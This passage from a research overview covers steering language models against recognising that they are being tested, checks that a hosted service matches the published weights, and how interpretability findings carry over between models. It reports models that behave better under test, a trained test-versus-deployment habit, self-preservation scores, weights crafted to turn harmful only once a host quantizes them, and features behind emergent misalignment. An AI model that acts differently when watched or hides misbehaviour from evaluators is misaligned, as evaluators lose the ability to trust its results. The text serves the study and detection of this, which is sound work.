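As in the refusal experiments, the researcher repeats the steering with random directions of the same length, to check whether any disturbance would have increased harmful answers as much as steering against recognition does. She also checks whether steering has damaged the model's competence, which can distort the result in either direction. A damaged model may look safe because it fails to carry out a harmful plan, or it may seem to have been hiding misconduct because it no longer understands the request well enough to refuse. In experiments by Heidari and colleagues, Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some steering strengths and layers. Reading a sample of the answers can reveal damage that ordinary benchmarks miss.

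A direction can pass both controls and still give misleading results, because it may affect refusal as well as recognition of the test. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model. They found the neurons whose activity changed most when the model wrote that it was being tested, then held them at their average values from the rest of its reasoning. Across QwQ-32B and three versions of OLMo 3, 12.6–51.8% of responses had mentioned being tested, depending on the model and benchmark. Holding 5,000 neurons fixed cut this to at most 1.4%, without reducing accuracy on general benchmarks.

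QwQ-32B also refused less often, even on questions where it had never mentioned a test. Holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered its refusal rate on these questions from 56.5% to 46.4%. Holding the same number of random neurons fixed, spread over the layers in the same way, lowered it to 54.5%.

Feng and colleagues then repeated the intervention without the part that lay along the refusal direction. In the toy model, where the first number drives refusal, this would turn a change of (−1, −4) into (0, −4). Mentions of tests stayed rare, and about half of the lost refusals came back. The researchers attribute 48–57% of the drop in refusals to the direct effect on refusal, 4–10% to the missing remarks about tests, and 39–47% to unstated recognition of tests or other internal changes. The direct share could be larger, because the single refusal direction they protected in each layer may not be the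 only one.

This is a serious problem for the simplest reading of these experiments, because steering that makes a model comply with more harmful requests may have weakened its refusals as well as its belief that it was being tested. The breakdown comes from one model, though, and the proportions may differ in others.

### Results in open models

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues tested steering on a model whose deployed behaviour they already knew. They trained a Llama Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters to write type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during tests but not in deployment. The model also learned to treat the name of a fictional evaluation company as a sure sign of a test. Steering the model to act as if deployed reduced the type hints even when the prompt included the company's name.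 The researchers had taken the steering direction from the original model, before this training, so they did not need examples of the hidden behaviour, which an auditor wouldn't have either. The experiment shows that the method can work, but not how often it would expose misbehaviour that arises naturally, because type hints are harmless and the researchers had planted the habit.

Later experiments on ordinary open models gave mixed results. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B in three layers while it responded to 200 harmful requests. Steering towards deployment lowered the share of successful attacks by 7.5 percentage points, and steering towards evaluation raised it by the same amount. Random directions had no such effect. The model was therefore safer when steered towards deployment, the opposite of what we would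 expect if it behaved well only under test.

Nayan and colleagues found that models complied with harmful requests less often both when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer and when it described the situation as real. Across 35 models, average compliance fell from 18.0% with the original wording to 13.2% with the first change and 12.2% with the second.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied the method to a different behaviour, a model's tendency to favour its own survival. In a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model, suppressing test recognition left the self-preservation score almost unchanged, while steering towards recognition lowered it from 56.7% to 39.9%. Recognition can influence this behaviour, but it doesn't seem to have lowered the original score. The unsteered model mentioned tests in only 0.8% of its answers, so there may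 have been little recognition to suppress.

One likely reason for the mixed results is that a model can hold different beliefs about what a test measures. It may try to be as helpful as possible if it thinks the test measures skill, but refuse if it thinks the test checks its refusals. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) drew this distinction in Qwen3-32B, using 55 prompts that often led the model to mention tests, and linked compliance to the belief that the test measured capability. A direction built from the word "evaluator" may combine the two beliefs.

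### Does recognition grow with model size?

If larger models recognise tests more reliably, good test results will become weaker evidence as models grow. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* that recognition follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in model size multiplies the measured quantity by the same factor. The researchers report studying 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but name only ten in the four families used for the curve. For each model, they built a direction in every layer from 203 pairs of prompts, tested it on 400 others, and recorded how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5.

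Several things weaken the claim. The researchers excluded the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, because they suspected that Qwen's training data had included test material. Gemma 3 27B did not fit the pattern, and gpt-oss-20b's score depended on its prompt template.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5, on prompts from the same source. It found that evaluation awareness did not grow steadily with model size within families.

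| Family | AUROC at the best layer, by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.711 (0.5B), 0.791 (1.5B), 0.792 (3B), 0.690 (7B), 0.754 (14B), 0.730 (32B) |
| Gemma 2 | 0.756 (2B), 0.660 (9B), 0.586 (27B) |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.873 (1B), 0.694 (3B) |

Two checks gave no sign that Qwen had memorised the prompts. When Manek asked the models directly whether a prompt came from a test, the smallest Gemma model was right 77.0% of the time and the largest was right 50.7% of the time, which is close to chance.

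Nayan and colleagues also measured answers in 37 models and found that AUROC rose weakly with size, by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase. Training a model to follow instructions raised the score by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Some of this ability was sensitivity to format. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but 0.508 on prompts that separated format from purpose.

Later training also affects how often a model mentions tests. Feng and colleagues found that OLMo 3 did so at similar rates after its first two stages of post-training, but much more often after the final stage, which uses reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A forecast based only on parameter count would miss that increase.

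Size may also change which cues a model relies on. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to explain why a prompt looked like a test. Models under 5 billion parameters cited formatting or artificial details more than 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for the largest models, which had 12 to 14 billion. The largest models more often recalled a known benchmark or reasoned about the prompt's purpose. Models' explanations don't always match their computations, but the effects of steering also differed by size. Steering reversed the "test" verdict on 39–41% of prompts in the largest models and on 15.5–23.5% in those under 5 billion.

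### Tests on Claude

Developers can run the same experiment on closed models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes how Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misalignment, apparently because the model recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers subtracted the difference in activations between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user. This seemed to stop the model from treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could measure its behaviour again. Nanda's account is informal and does not give the rate of misbehaviour after steering. Feng and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card (published safety report) for Claude Opus 4.5 for another case in which steering changed safety-related behaviour.

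These tests examined models that Anthropic was about to sell, whereas Hua and colleagues examined a model with a planted habit. Hua and colleagues could check their results because they knew how their model would behave when it believed it was deployed, but Anthropic did not know this about its own models. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2026 Anthropic system card reporting that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

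An alternative to steering is to make tests more realistic. Google DeepMind's interpretability team expects this to help for a while and then probably fail as models come to recognise even realistic tests as tests. The team favours adding steering because it has different weaknesses.

### Interpreting a rise from 0.5% to 6%

Suppose a model takes a harmful action in 0.5% of test runs, and in 6% when a researcher suppresses its recognition that it is being tested. With 1,000 runs per condition, the difference is far too large to be chance. The researcher then adds two controls and gets the results below. All figures in this example are invented.

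| Condition | Harmful actions in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| No steering | 5 |
| Random directions of equal size, on average | 8 |
| Recognition suppressed, refusal direction protected | 35 |
| Recognition suppressed | 60 |

If the effects are additive, which they may not be, general disturbance accounts for 3 of the 55 extra harmful actions and weakened refusal for 25. The other 27 are consistent with the model having behaved well because it recognised the test. But the direction may instead represent something else that distinguishes a real user from an evaluator, such as greater trust in the person asking, or it may weaken refusal through a route that the researcher did not protect.

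She could separate these explanations by applying the same steering to real requests that the model shows no sign of treating as tests. If harmful actions increase by a similar amount, the steering is probably doing something other than stopping the model from recognising tests. She could also make the scenarios more realistic without steering. If recognising tests had been suppressing harmful actions, those actions should become more common, mainly in the scenarios the model had recognised as tests. She could measure the effect of stated recognition alone by deleting only the remarks about testing from the model's written reasoning.

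Even if recognition explained the entire rise, 6% would not be the rate of misbehaviour in deployment. Steering may suppress recognition only some of the time. If the model still recognised half of the tests and misbehaved in 0.5% of those, it would have to misbehave in 11.5% of the rest to average 6%. Test scenarios also contain far more temptation than ordinary work. If one real conversation in 10,000 contained a similar temptation, a 6% rate would mean about six harmful actions per million conversations.

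Removing one cue of testing does not reproduce the range of real use. The steered model still faces only the situations that the test's designers thought of, while real users bring long conversations, unfamiliar tools and unexpected requests. Other cues also remain. When Singh and Chaudhary combined steering with edits to the prompts, their models still classified about 30% of the prompts as tests.

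A model doesn't always believe that it is deployed, even when real users are prompting it. The model that Donnelly and colleagues trained put its § on 14.8% of prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, though some of those users may have been testing the chatbot. Steering a model to believe that it is never being tested may therefore put it in a state that it would not always be in during deployment.

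## Checking that the system in use is the model that was analysed

In most of these experiments, researchers loaded the weights themselves and controlled every input. Many people instead use an open-weight model through a hosting company, and see only a model name and the text returned. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that users cannot tell from the name exactly what they are using, because hosts of the same model can differ in precision, safety filters, context length and speed. A finding about refusal in the published weights applies to a service only if the refusal mechanism is intact there and the service's inputs still trigger it.

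### What can separate the weights from the service

| Difference | What it changes |
|---|---|
| A different checkpoint | The internal mechanism, because the weights differ |
| Reduced numerical precision | The internal mechanism, usually slightly, because rounding alters the weights |
| Prompt format | Only the inputs |
| Hidden instructions | Only the inputs |
| Sampling settings | What users see, although each chosen token also becomes an input to the next step |
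| External filters | Only what users see, unless a filter stops the request before it reaches the model |
| Tools | The inputs, because results return to the model, and what its answers can do |
| Later fine-tuning | The internal mechanism |

Hosts often save memory by quantizing a model, which means storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. In the toy model, where the threshold for refusal is 2, rounding to whole numbers would turn a narrow refusal at 2.1 into compliance, while a refusal at 3 would survive. Real models seem to behave similarly. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites a comparison in which 4-bit rounding broke the refusals that were weakest in the full-precision model. It also cites evidence that the refusal direction survives two common forms of quantization. Audits differ on whether quantization makes models refuse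 more or less overall, and the effect varies with the model and the method. A malicious developer can also prepare weights that behave well until a host rounds them, so someone who analysed only the full-precision release would examine the harmless version.

Changes to the inputs can disrupt behaviour just as badly, even though the weights stay the same. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Moonshot's Kimi K2 with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. On a benchmark of about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service made 1,286 valid tool calls and the vLLM copy made 218. The main cause was a missing marker at the end of the prompt, which signals the start of the model's turn. Without it, the model continued the conversation as plain text. Fixing the prompt format raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000.

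Many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request did not offer. Moonshot's official service prevents these calls with a component that blocks the model from choosing the corresponding tokens. Analysing the weights therefore would not explain why Kimi K2 never calls an unavailable tool on that service.

Billed token counts sometimes reveal hidden instructions. *AgentProv* (2026) compares the number of input tokens that a provider reports with the number that the official prompt format would produce. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) reports that, by this comparison, 44% of 75 open-weight endpoints (each being one provider's offering of one model) departed from the official format, some because of added system prompts. The method can miss added text that providers don't bill for. Parikh found five closed models that correctly gave the day's date although their billed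 token counts left no room for text containing it.

### Testing identity from outputs

Before 2024, outside auditors mostly compared services by their scores on short-answer benchmarks. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed comparing the whole distribution of answers. The auditor runs the published weights herself, collects several completions for each of a set of prompts, and collects the same number from the service. She then computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

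MMD = S_reference + S_service − 2 × S_between,

where S_reference is the average similarity of two reference completions to the same prompt, S_service is the same quantity for the service, and S_between compares one completion from each. Similarity is the number of positions at which two texts have the same token or character. If the three averages are 12, 14 and 10, the MMD is 12 + 14 − 20 = 6. To find out whether chance could produce a 6, the auditor shuffles the labels "reference" and "service" among the completions many times and recomputes the statistic. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles give 6 or more, she rejects equality at the 1% level.

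In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration about three times in four (median power 77.4%). It was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It often detected fine-tuning on programming data even though the test prompts came from Wikipedia, because training on one subject had changed the model's answers on others.

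Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of the endpoints differed from Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. No endpoint from Together.ai failed the test. Liang, a co-author, co-founded that company. The researchers disclose this interest and state that they shared nothing with any provider before publication.

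A rejection means only that the answers differ, and the difference may have nothing to do with safety. On programming problems, the size of the MMD explained about 39% of the variation in how far accuracy differed between providers. Parikh cites a finding that the test rejected genuine models 67% of the time when the provider had added a system prompt. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used the test on unofficial resellers of closed models, cautions that a pass does not certify faithful serving because the test covers only the sampled prompts.

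Parikh's own method identifies which known model a service most resembles. He recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer to requests such as "Name a bird", then attributed new answers to the model most likely to have produced them. From 40 one-word answers, he identified the right model 92.5% of the time. In October 2026 he audited 96 endpoints of 13 open models, and 92 matched the advertised model.

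One of the four exceptions, sold as Llama 4 Maverick, answered like Google's Gemma 4 31B. It gave its name as Gemma 4 in two of three replies, and the token counts the provider billed for three test messages exactly matched Gemma 4's. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. Another endpoint, sold as Kimi K2.5, was probably the right model with its reasoning turned off. Parikh could not resolve the other two.

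Eighteen of the 92 matched services differed measurably from other hosts of the same model, so a match does not establish that a service behaves like the published weights. A copy with its refusals removed might also match, because it might still name the same birds and poets.

A stricter check is possible when the auditor has the weights and can make the host's choice of tokens predictable. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, had the host and the auditor use the same random seed, so that both should choose nearly the same tokens. The auditor feeds the host's answer through her own copy and computes, at each token,

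gap = score of her copy's choice − score of the host's token,

where both scores come from her copy and include the shared random numbers. If her copy scores its own choice at 8.1 and the host's token at 8.0, rounding could explain the gap. A gap of 5 would be much harder to explain. Some tolerance is necessary because the order of arithmetic operations varies with a server's load. One large model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, even though the settings always selected the most probable token.

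Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest copies, and the average gap distinguished 4-bit from reference weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. If the host also sends compressed activations, two tokens are enough, but activations alone can't prove that the model chose the tokens in the answer. For existing services that don't share a seed, the auditor can request the most probable token every time. A hidden system prompt would also produce gaps, because the auditor's copy would receive a different input.

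Tests based only on output text can also miss a host that sends just a fraction of requests to a cheaper model, because the other requests dilute any average difference. *API-TAIL* (2026) therefore looks for individual answers that are very improbable under the claimed model. Detection depends on the choice of questions as well. In tests on a small Qwen3 model, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that one kind of request for random symbols exposed a 4-bit copy in 42% of queries, while another did so in 6%, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 5%.

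Moonshot's K2 Vendor Verifier sends a fixed set of requests to a host and compares the tool calls with those of the official service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues report that some hosts reached only 61–72% similarity on this test. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, published with Kimi K2.6, describes a broader set of checks. Moonshot had traced many complaints about K2 Thinking to incorrect sampling settings, so the new verifier first checks that the host enforces the correct ones. It then tests image processing, tool calls, programming and long mathematical answers, because rounding damage goes unnoticed in short answers. The full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

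None of the checks Moonshot lists measures refusals, so a host could pass them all and still comply with more harmful requests than the reference model does. Results can also go out of date, since *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that a host's quality depends on the task and drifts over time.

### A drop from 92 refusals to 78

Suppose the reference model refuses 92 of 100 harmful prompts and the service refuses 78 of 100. Together they refuse 170 of 200, or 85%. If both had the same true refusal rate, the standard test for two proportions would give

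z = (0.92 − 0.78) / √(0.85 × 0.15 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.8.

A gap this large in either direction would arise by chance in about 0.6% of such comparisons. The service therefore very probably refuses less often on prompts of this kind, by about 4 to 24 percentage points (95% interval).

This formula assumes two independent samples of prompts. If the auditor sent the same 100 prompts to both systems, she should instead count the prompts on which they disagreed. If the service complied with 16 that the reference refused, and refused 2 that the reference answered, the statistic is (16 − 2)/√(16 + 2) ≈ 3.3, which is stronger evidence of a difference than the first formula gives for the same totals. Comparing individual prompts can also reveal differences that the totals hide, since two systems can each refuse 92 prompts without refusing the same ones.

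Neither statistic identifies the cause. A different checkpoint, rounding, a hidden instruction or a higher sampling temperature could each produce 78 refusals. A change in the wording of refusals could also do so if the auditor counts refusals by looking for stock phrases.

Because she has the weights, she can try to reproduce the drop. Suppose the reference model refuses 90 prompts when rounded to 4 bits, and 79 at full precision with an added instruction to be as helpful as possible. An added instruction is then the better explanation, particularly if the same prompts change in both systems and the provider bills for more input tokens than she sent. But light fine-tuning could have a similar effect, so the match doesn't prove that she has found the cause. If the service turns out to use the original weights, her account of the refusal mechanism may still be correct, and the service may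 be supplying inputs to which the mechanism responds weakly.

### Rechecking a finding after the weights change

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that open models tend to go through many stages of modification after release, by different people and sometimes in different countries. Some people remove refusals on purpose, but fine-tuning a model for a harmless task can also weaken them. According to *Aligned but Fragile* (2026), even hardware faults or random noise in the weights may weaken refusals.

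The toy model shows how a modification can invalidate one finding but not another. Suppose fine-tuning on customer-service conversations makes its MLP add a quarter of the second number to the first instead of half. The bomb request then ends at (2, 4) rather than (3, 4), and the model complies. A probe on the second number still detects the harmful request perfectly, so the finding that the model recognises harm holds for the derivative, but recognition no longer leads to refusal.

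Researchers can recheck such findings by model diffing, which means comparing the internals of two versions of a model. They run both versions on the same prompts and look for the layers where the activations diverge. They then repeat the original experiments on the new version to check whether the probe still works and whether erasing the refusal direction still changes the answers. Last, they copy suspect components from the original into the derivative. In the toy model, restoring the old MLP weight brings the first number back to 3 and the refusal returns, so the change to that weight explains the loss. Zong and colleagues used the same kind of transplant to locate what safety training had added.

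Comparing the two versions can mislead. Narrow fine-tuning leaves conspicuous traces that may have little to do with the behaviour in question. After heavy retraining, a component may no longer play the same role in both versions, so a transplant that fails to restore refusal is hard to interpret. A flaw that both versions share will not appear as a difference.

The researcher also needs to know which original model to compare with. Writer has not named a base model for Palmyra X5, a model it sells. Parikh found that Palmyra's one-word answers are closest to those of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, and vice versa. This suggests that the two models are related but doesn't prove it. A diff between them would require Palmyra's weights as well as Qwen's.

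### Knowledge a model lacks and knowledge it withholds

A model that gives no useful answer about a dangerous virus may have learned the information and been trained not to reveal it, or it may never have learned it. The two cases can look identical in an ordinary test, but modifying the weights to weaken refusals exposes the information only if the model learned it.

Researchers can test whether knowledge of a subject is still in a model's weights by training the model further on that subject and measuring how quickly it improves. The knowledge was probably still there if the model recovers it after a little training, and probably absent if the model improves no faster than one that was never trained on the subject. This comparison is essential because a capable model with broad training in biology, for example, will learn virology quickly even if it had no knowledge of virology before.

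O'Brien and colleagues applied this reasoning in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute took part in the study and summarises the result in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. Filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting later harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance. Casper and colleagues note that the filter took less than 1% of the compute needed to train the model, but also removed many harmless documents.

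The filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in their prompts. A model that lacks this information when run on a laptop without web search may therefore supply it when the same weights run in a service that has web search.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering training data can keep a model from learning a whole scientific field, but that it has been less successful with narrow scientific topics and with general tendencies such as toxicity. They also cite a test on gpt-oss in which filtering was ineffective. Refusing harmful requests is also a general tendency, so filtering cannot make refusals permanent.

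*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to provide the benefit of filtering while keeping the knowledge available to approved users. The method adds a small group of neurons to every MLP layer for each sensitive subject. Training on virology text updates the virology neurons, but updates the general weights less often or not at all. Deleting the virology neurons afterwards should remove most of the model's knowledge of virology.

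The researchers tested this on models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. The text on each subject was about 0.25% the size of the general data. Deleting a module removed the capability nearly as well as never training on the subject. They then fine-tuned the models to recover the lost capabilities. Both the modular and the filtered models strongly resisted this. A model treated with MaxEnt, a method for making a trained model forget, returned almost to the level of a model trained on everything, because MaxEnt had suppressed the knowledge without removing it.

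The experiments measured how well models predicted text about each subject, not whether they could help someone cause harm. None of the models had learned to follow instructions, and Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to its products. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, the gap between a model without the virology module and one trained on everything grew with size, but even without the module, larger models were still better at virology than smaller ones. For an open release, the developer would have to leave the module out of the published files, since anyone who received it could switch it on.

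In modular training, the developer decides in advance where the knowledge should go and can delete it to check. The evidence therefore doesn't depend on finding the knowledge in a finished network, which is another difference from the searches for refusal circuits.

### Measuring internals during use

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can settle some of these questions. It can compute a checksum of the model files, a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, and compare it with the published one. It also knows which prompt, precision and filters it uses. It can record activations while real users talk to the model, which the user of a closed service can't do. For example, the company could run a probe for harmful intent on every request and send suspicious ones to a second check, even when the model's answer looks harmless.

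Probes are hard to use in practice because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a probe detects 90% of harmful requests and raises false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones, and that one request in 10,000 is harmful. Among a million requests, it will catch 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. If ordinary requests come to look different from the training examples and the false-alarm rate rises to 5%, it will raise about 50,000 false alarms.

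A change of format alone can cause such a shift, as it did for Devbunova's first probe for test recognition. An update to the serving software can also cause one. If the new version leaves out the marker that opens the model's turn, a probe trained on the last token of the prompt will read a different token.

A fall in detection is harder to notice than a rise in false alarms. In the example, the probe misses ten harmful requests among roughly 990,000 that raise no alarm, so a reviewer who read a random thousand of those would almost certainly find none of the ten. To measure detection, the company has to send known harmful requests through the live system, with the same prompt format, instructions and tools that its users get, and count how many the probe catches. It has to repeat the test after every change to the model or the software around it.

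## Carrying a finding from a small model to a larger one

The refusal circuits described earlier were found in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, but the strongest open models are far larger. Someone who runs a large model can use a small model's circuit only if something about it also holds in the large model. Researchers sometimes report that two models contain "the same circuit", but this phrase can mean several things.

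### Five ways for two circuits to match

Attention heads are identified by layer and number, such as layer 3, head 1. The numbering within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect two copies of a model trained from different random starts to use the same head for the same job. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) borrowed an idea from neuroscience, where researchers compare cell types across animals by function, location, timing and connections. He proposed five kinds of correspondence between circuits and tested some of them on attention heads that attend to the previous token.

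Such heads are simple and useful for predicting text. They also supply information to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "Ada Lovelace" appears early in a text, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada". For every head, Trott computed

R = average over tokens of (attention from each token to the one before it),

leaving out the first token, which has no predecessor. An R of 0.8 means that 80% of the head's attention goes to the previous token. He measured R on ten English stories in the Pythia models, using nine random seeds (different random starts) at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

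| Correspondence | What it would mean for these heads | Trott's result |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job in both models | Heads with the right attention pattern emerged across seeds and sizes, but he did not test their effect on predictions |
| Developmental | They appear at the same point in training | Strong: they emerged after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | They sit in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Weak: the smallest models had them in layer 3 or layer 4, and different sizes agreed little |
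| Relational | They connect to the same kinds of component, such as induction heads | Not tested |
| Configurational | Their weights or activations have the same geometry | Not tested |

The curves of R over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because any two curves that stay flat, rise once at about the same time and level off will correlate strongly. The models learned from the same data, which may explain the shared timing. Larger models still developed these heads slightly earlier and more sharply, and reached higher values of R.

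The kind of correspondence a researcher needs depends on what she wants to reuse. Any claim about a shared mechanism requires functional correspondence, which Trott calls the minimal standard. To predict the effect of removing a head, she also needs to know that the head connects to the same kinds of component in both models. To reuse a probe or a steering vector without refitting it, she needs matching geometry, which the rotated toy model lacked. Researchers cannot check developmental correspondence for most released models, because the developers publish no intermediate checkpoints.

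### A stable algorithm carried out by changing heads

The best evidence that circuits carry over between model sizes comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They traced the circuits for four tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. The tasks were completing a sentence with the right name, choosing a pronoun, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a war's end year with one later than its start year. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

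They looked most closely at the name task described earlier for GPT-2 Small, in which the model has to name Mary as the person John gives a drink to. A Pythia model does this in three steps. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others, called S-inhibition heads, use this to turn attention away from "John". Name movers then copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

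To find out whether a model still used this algorithm, Tigges and colleagues calculated for each step

share = (effect of removing the expected heads) / (effect of removing every component that could feed that step).

If removing the S-inhibition heads' signal to the name movers lowers the preference for "Mary" by 3 points, and removing everything upstream lowers it by 4, the S-inhibition heads' share of the effect is 75%. Once the circuit had formed, the shares were generally above 50% in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and above 70% for the circuit's final step. None changed dramatically during later training.

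The individual heads did change. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The main head for continuing number sequences lost that function near the end of training, just as a head six layers later gained it. The model's performance stayed stable throughout. A researcher who had recorded only which heads implemented the algorithm would have had to identify them again, even though the algorithm itself had lasted.

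Some details of the algorithm also varied. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit lacked a type of head that the larger models used to detect repeated names. Circuit size tended to increase with model size, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task, so a diagram from a small model will probably leave out components of a larger model's circuit. A difference between model families was more serious. In GPT-2 Small, copy-suppression heads make the right name less likely, but in Pythia they help by suppressing the wrong one. Anyone relying on the GPT-2 diagram would have predicted that removing these heads would improve Pythia's answers, but removing them makes the answers worse.

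The choice of tasks limits how far the result generalises. Tigges and colleagues needed tasks that small models can do, and nearly all the models ended up performing about equally well on them. Much of the concern about large models is about abilities that small models lack. The researchers expect that harder tasks, which allow more than one method of solution, may show different trends. They also studied only one model family, with a shared architecture and training data, and did not examine fine-tuning.

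### Persona features in GPT-4o and in open models

A finding more relevant to safety involves emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task causes harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. For example, models trained only to write insecure code have sometimes produced fantasies about world domination. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, compared sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-4o before and after such training. It found several features linked to unpleasant characters and named the most influential one the "toxic persona".

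In text from GPT-4o's original training data, this feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, the jailbreak prompts that activated it most tried to give the assistant a different character. Adding the feature to the original model's activations made the model misaligned. A later OpenAI post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined features whose activity had fallen and found several that realigned misaligned models when strengthened.

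Researchers have since found similar features in smaller open models. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* reports a partial replication in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers did this work in May 2025 and stopped when they learned of OpenAI's, so they had not set out to confirm a known result. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compares four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, and features related to safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. Steering a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases. Steering also returned misaligned models to nearly their original rate of misaligned answers.

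The second steering result, in which a misaligned model was brought back to normal, is better evidence that the feature is part of what fine-tuning changed. The first result is weaker because many directions might make a model misbehave if it is steered strongly enough, and 62% is the highest rate rather than a typical one.

The features in the two models respond to similar text and have similar effects, but this doesn't establish that they match in finer detail. Each model has its own activation space and its own autoencoder, and people or other models wrote the labels, so two features labelled "deception" could respond to quite different inputs. A stricter test would run the same thousand passages through both models, rank the passages by how strongly they activate each feature, and check whether the two rankings are similar.

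Shared training text may explain why the features recur. Vetter and colleagues searched a million documents from an open training corpus for text associated with the causal features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Most large models learn from web text of this kind. If shared text is the reason, similar features should appear in larger models trained on similar text, and should be weaker or absent in a model trained with such stories filtered out. Researchers could test both predictions on open models.

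### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

A small model is no help in studying a behaviour it lacks. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. It chose the right letter 68% of the time on a standard benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter version got 26%, about what guessing would give, and 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters. The smaller model seems to have had some of the knowledge without the ability to connect an answer to its label.

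The standard methods ran on the large model without much trouble. Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. Lieberum and colleagues found 45 of these components that together accounted for 80% of the direct effect in favour of the correct letter. When they copied the activations of all 45 from one question into a run on another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

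Explaining what the components compute was harder. One group, the "correct letter" heads, attended from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer. The researchers suspected that these heads represented an item's place in a list, such as "second option". They compressed the relevant part of each head's computation to three dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions, which seemed to support a simple explanation.

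They then changed the prompts. Replacing the line breaks between options with other separators made little difference. When random capital letters replaced A, B, C and D, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did poorly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads were therefore responding partly to position in a list and partly to the particular letters A to D. A researcher who tested only ordinary questions would have accepted a partly correct explanation.

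Several other results remained unexplained. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when the researchers counted every route through the network. The study mainly covered the last steps of the circuit, on six subjects chosen because Chinchilla did well on them.

Lieberum and colleagues show that finding the important components of a large model is much easier than working out what those components represent. Their results don't show that size made the mechanism messier, because they did not run the same tests on a small model that could do the task. An explanation of a small model might also fail on random letters.

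### Similar representations and different computations

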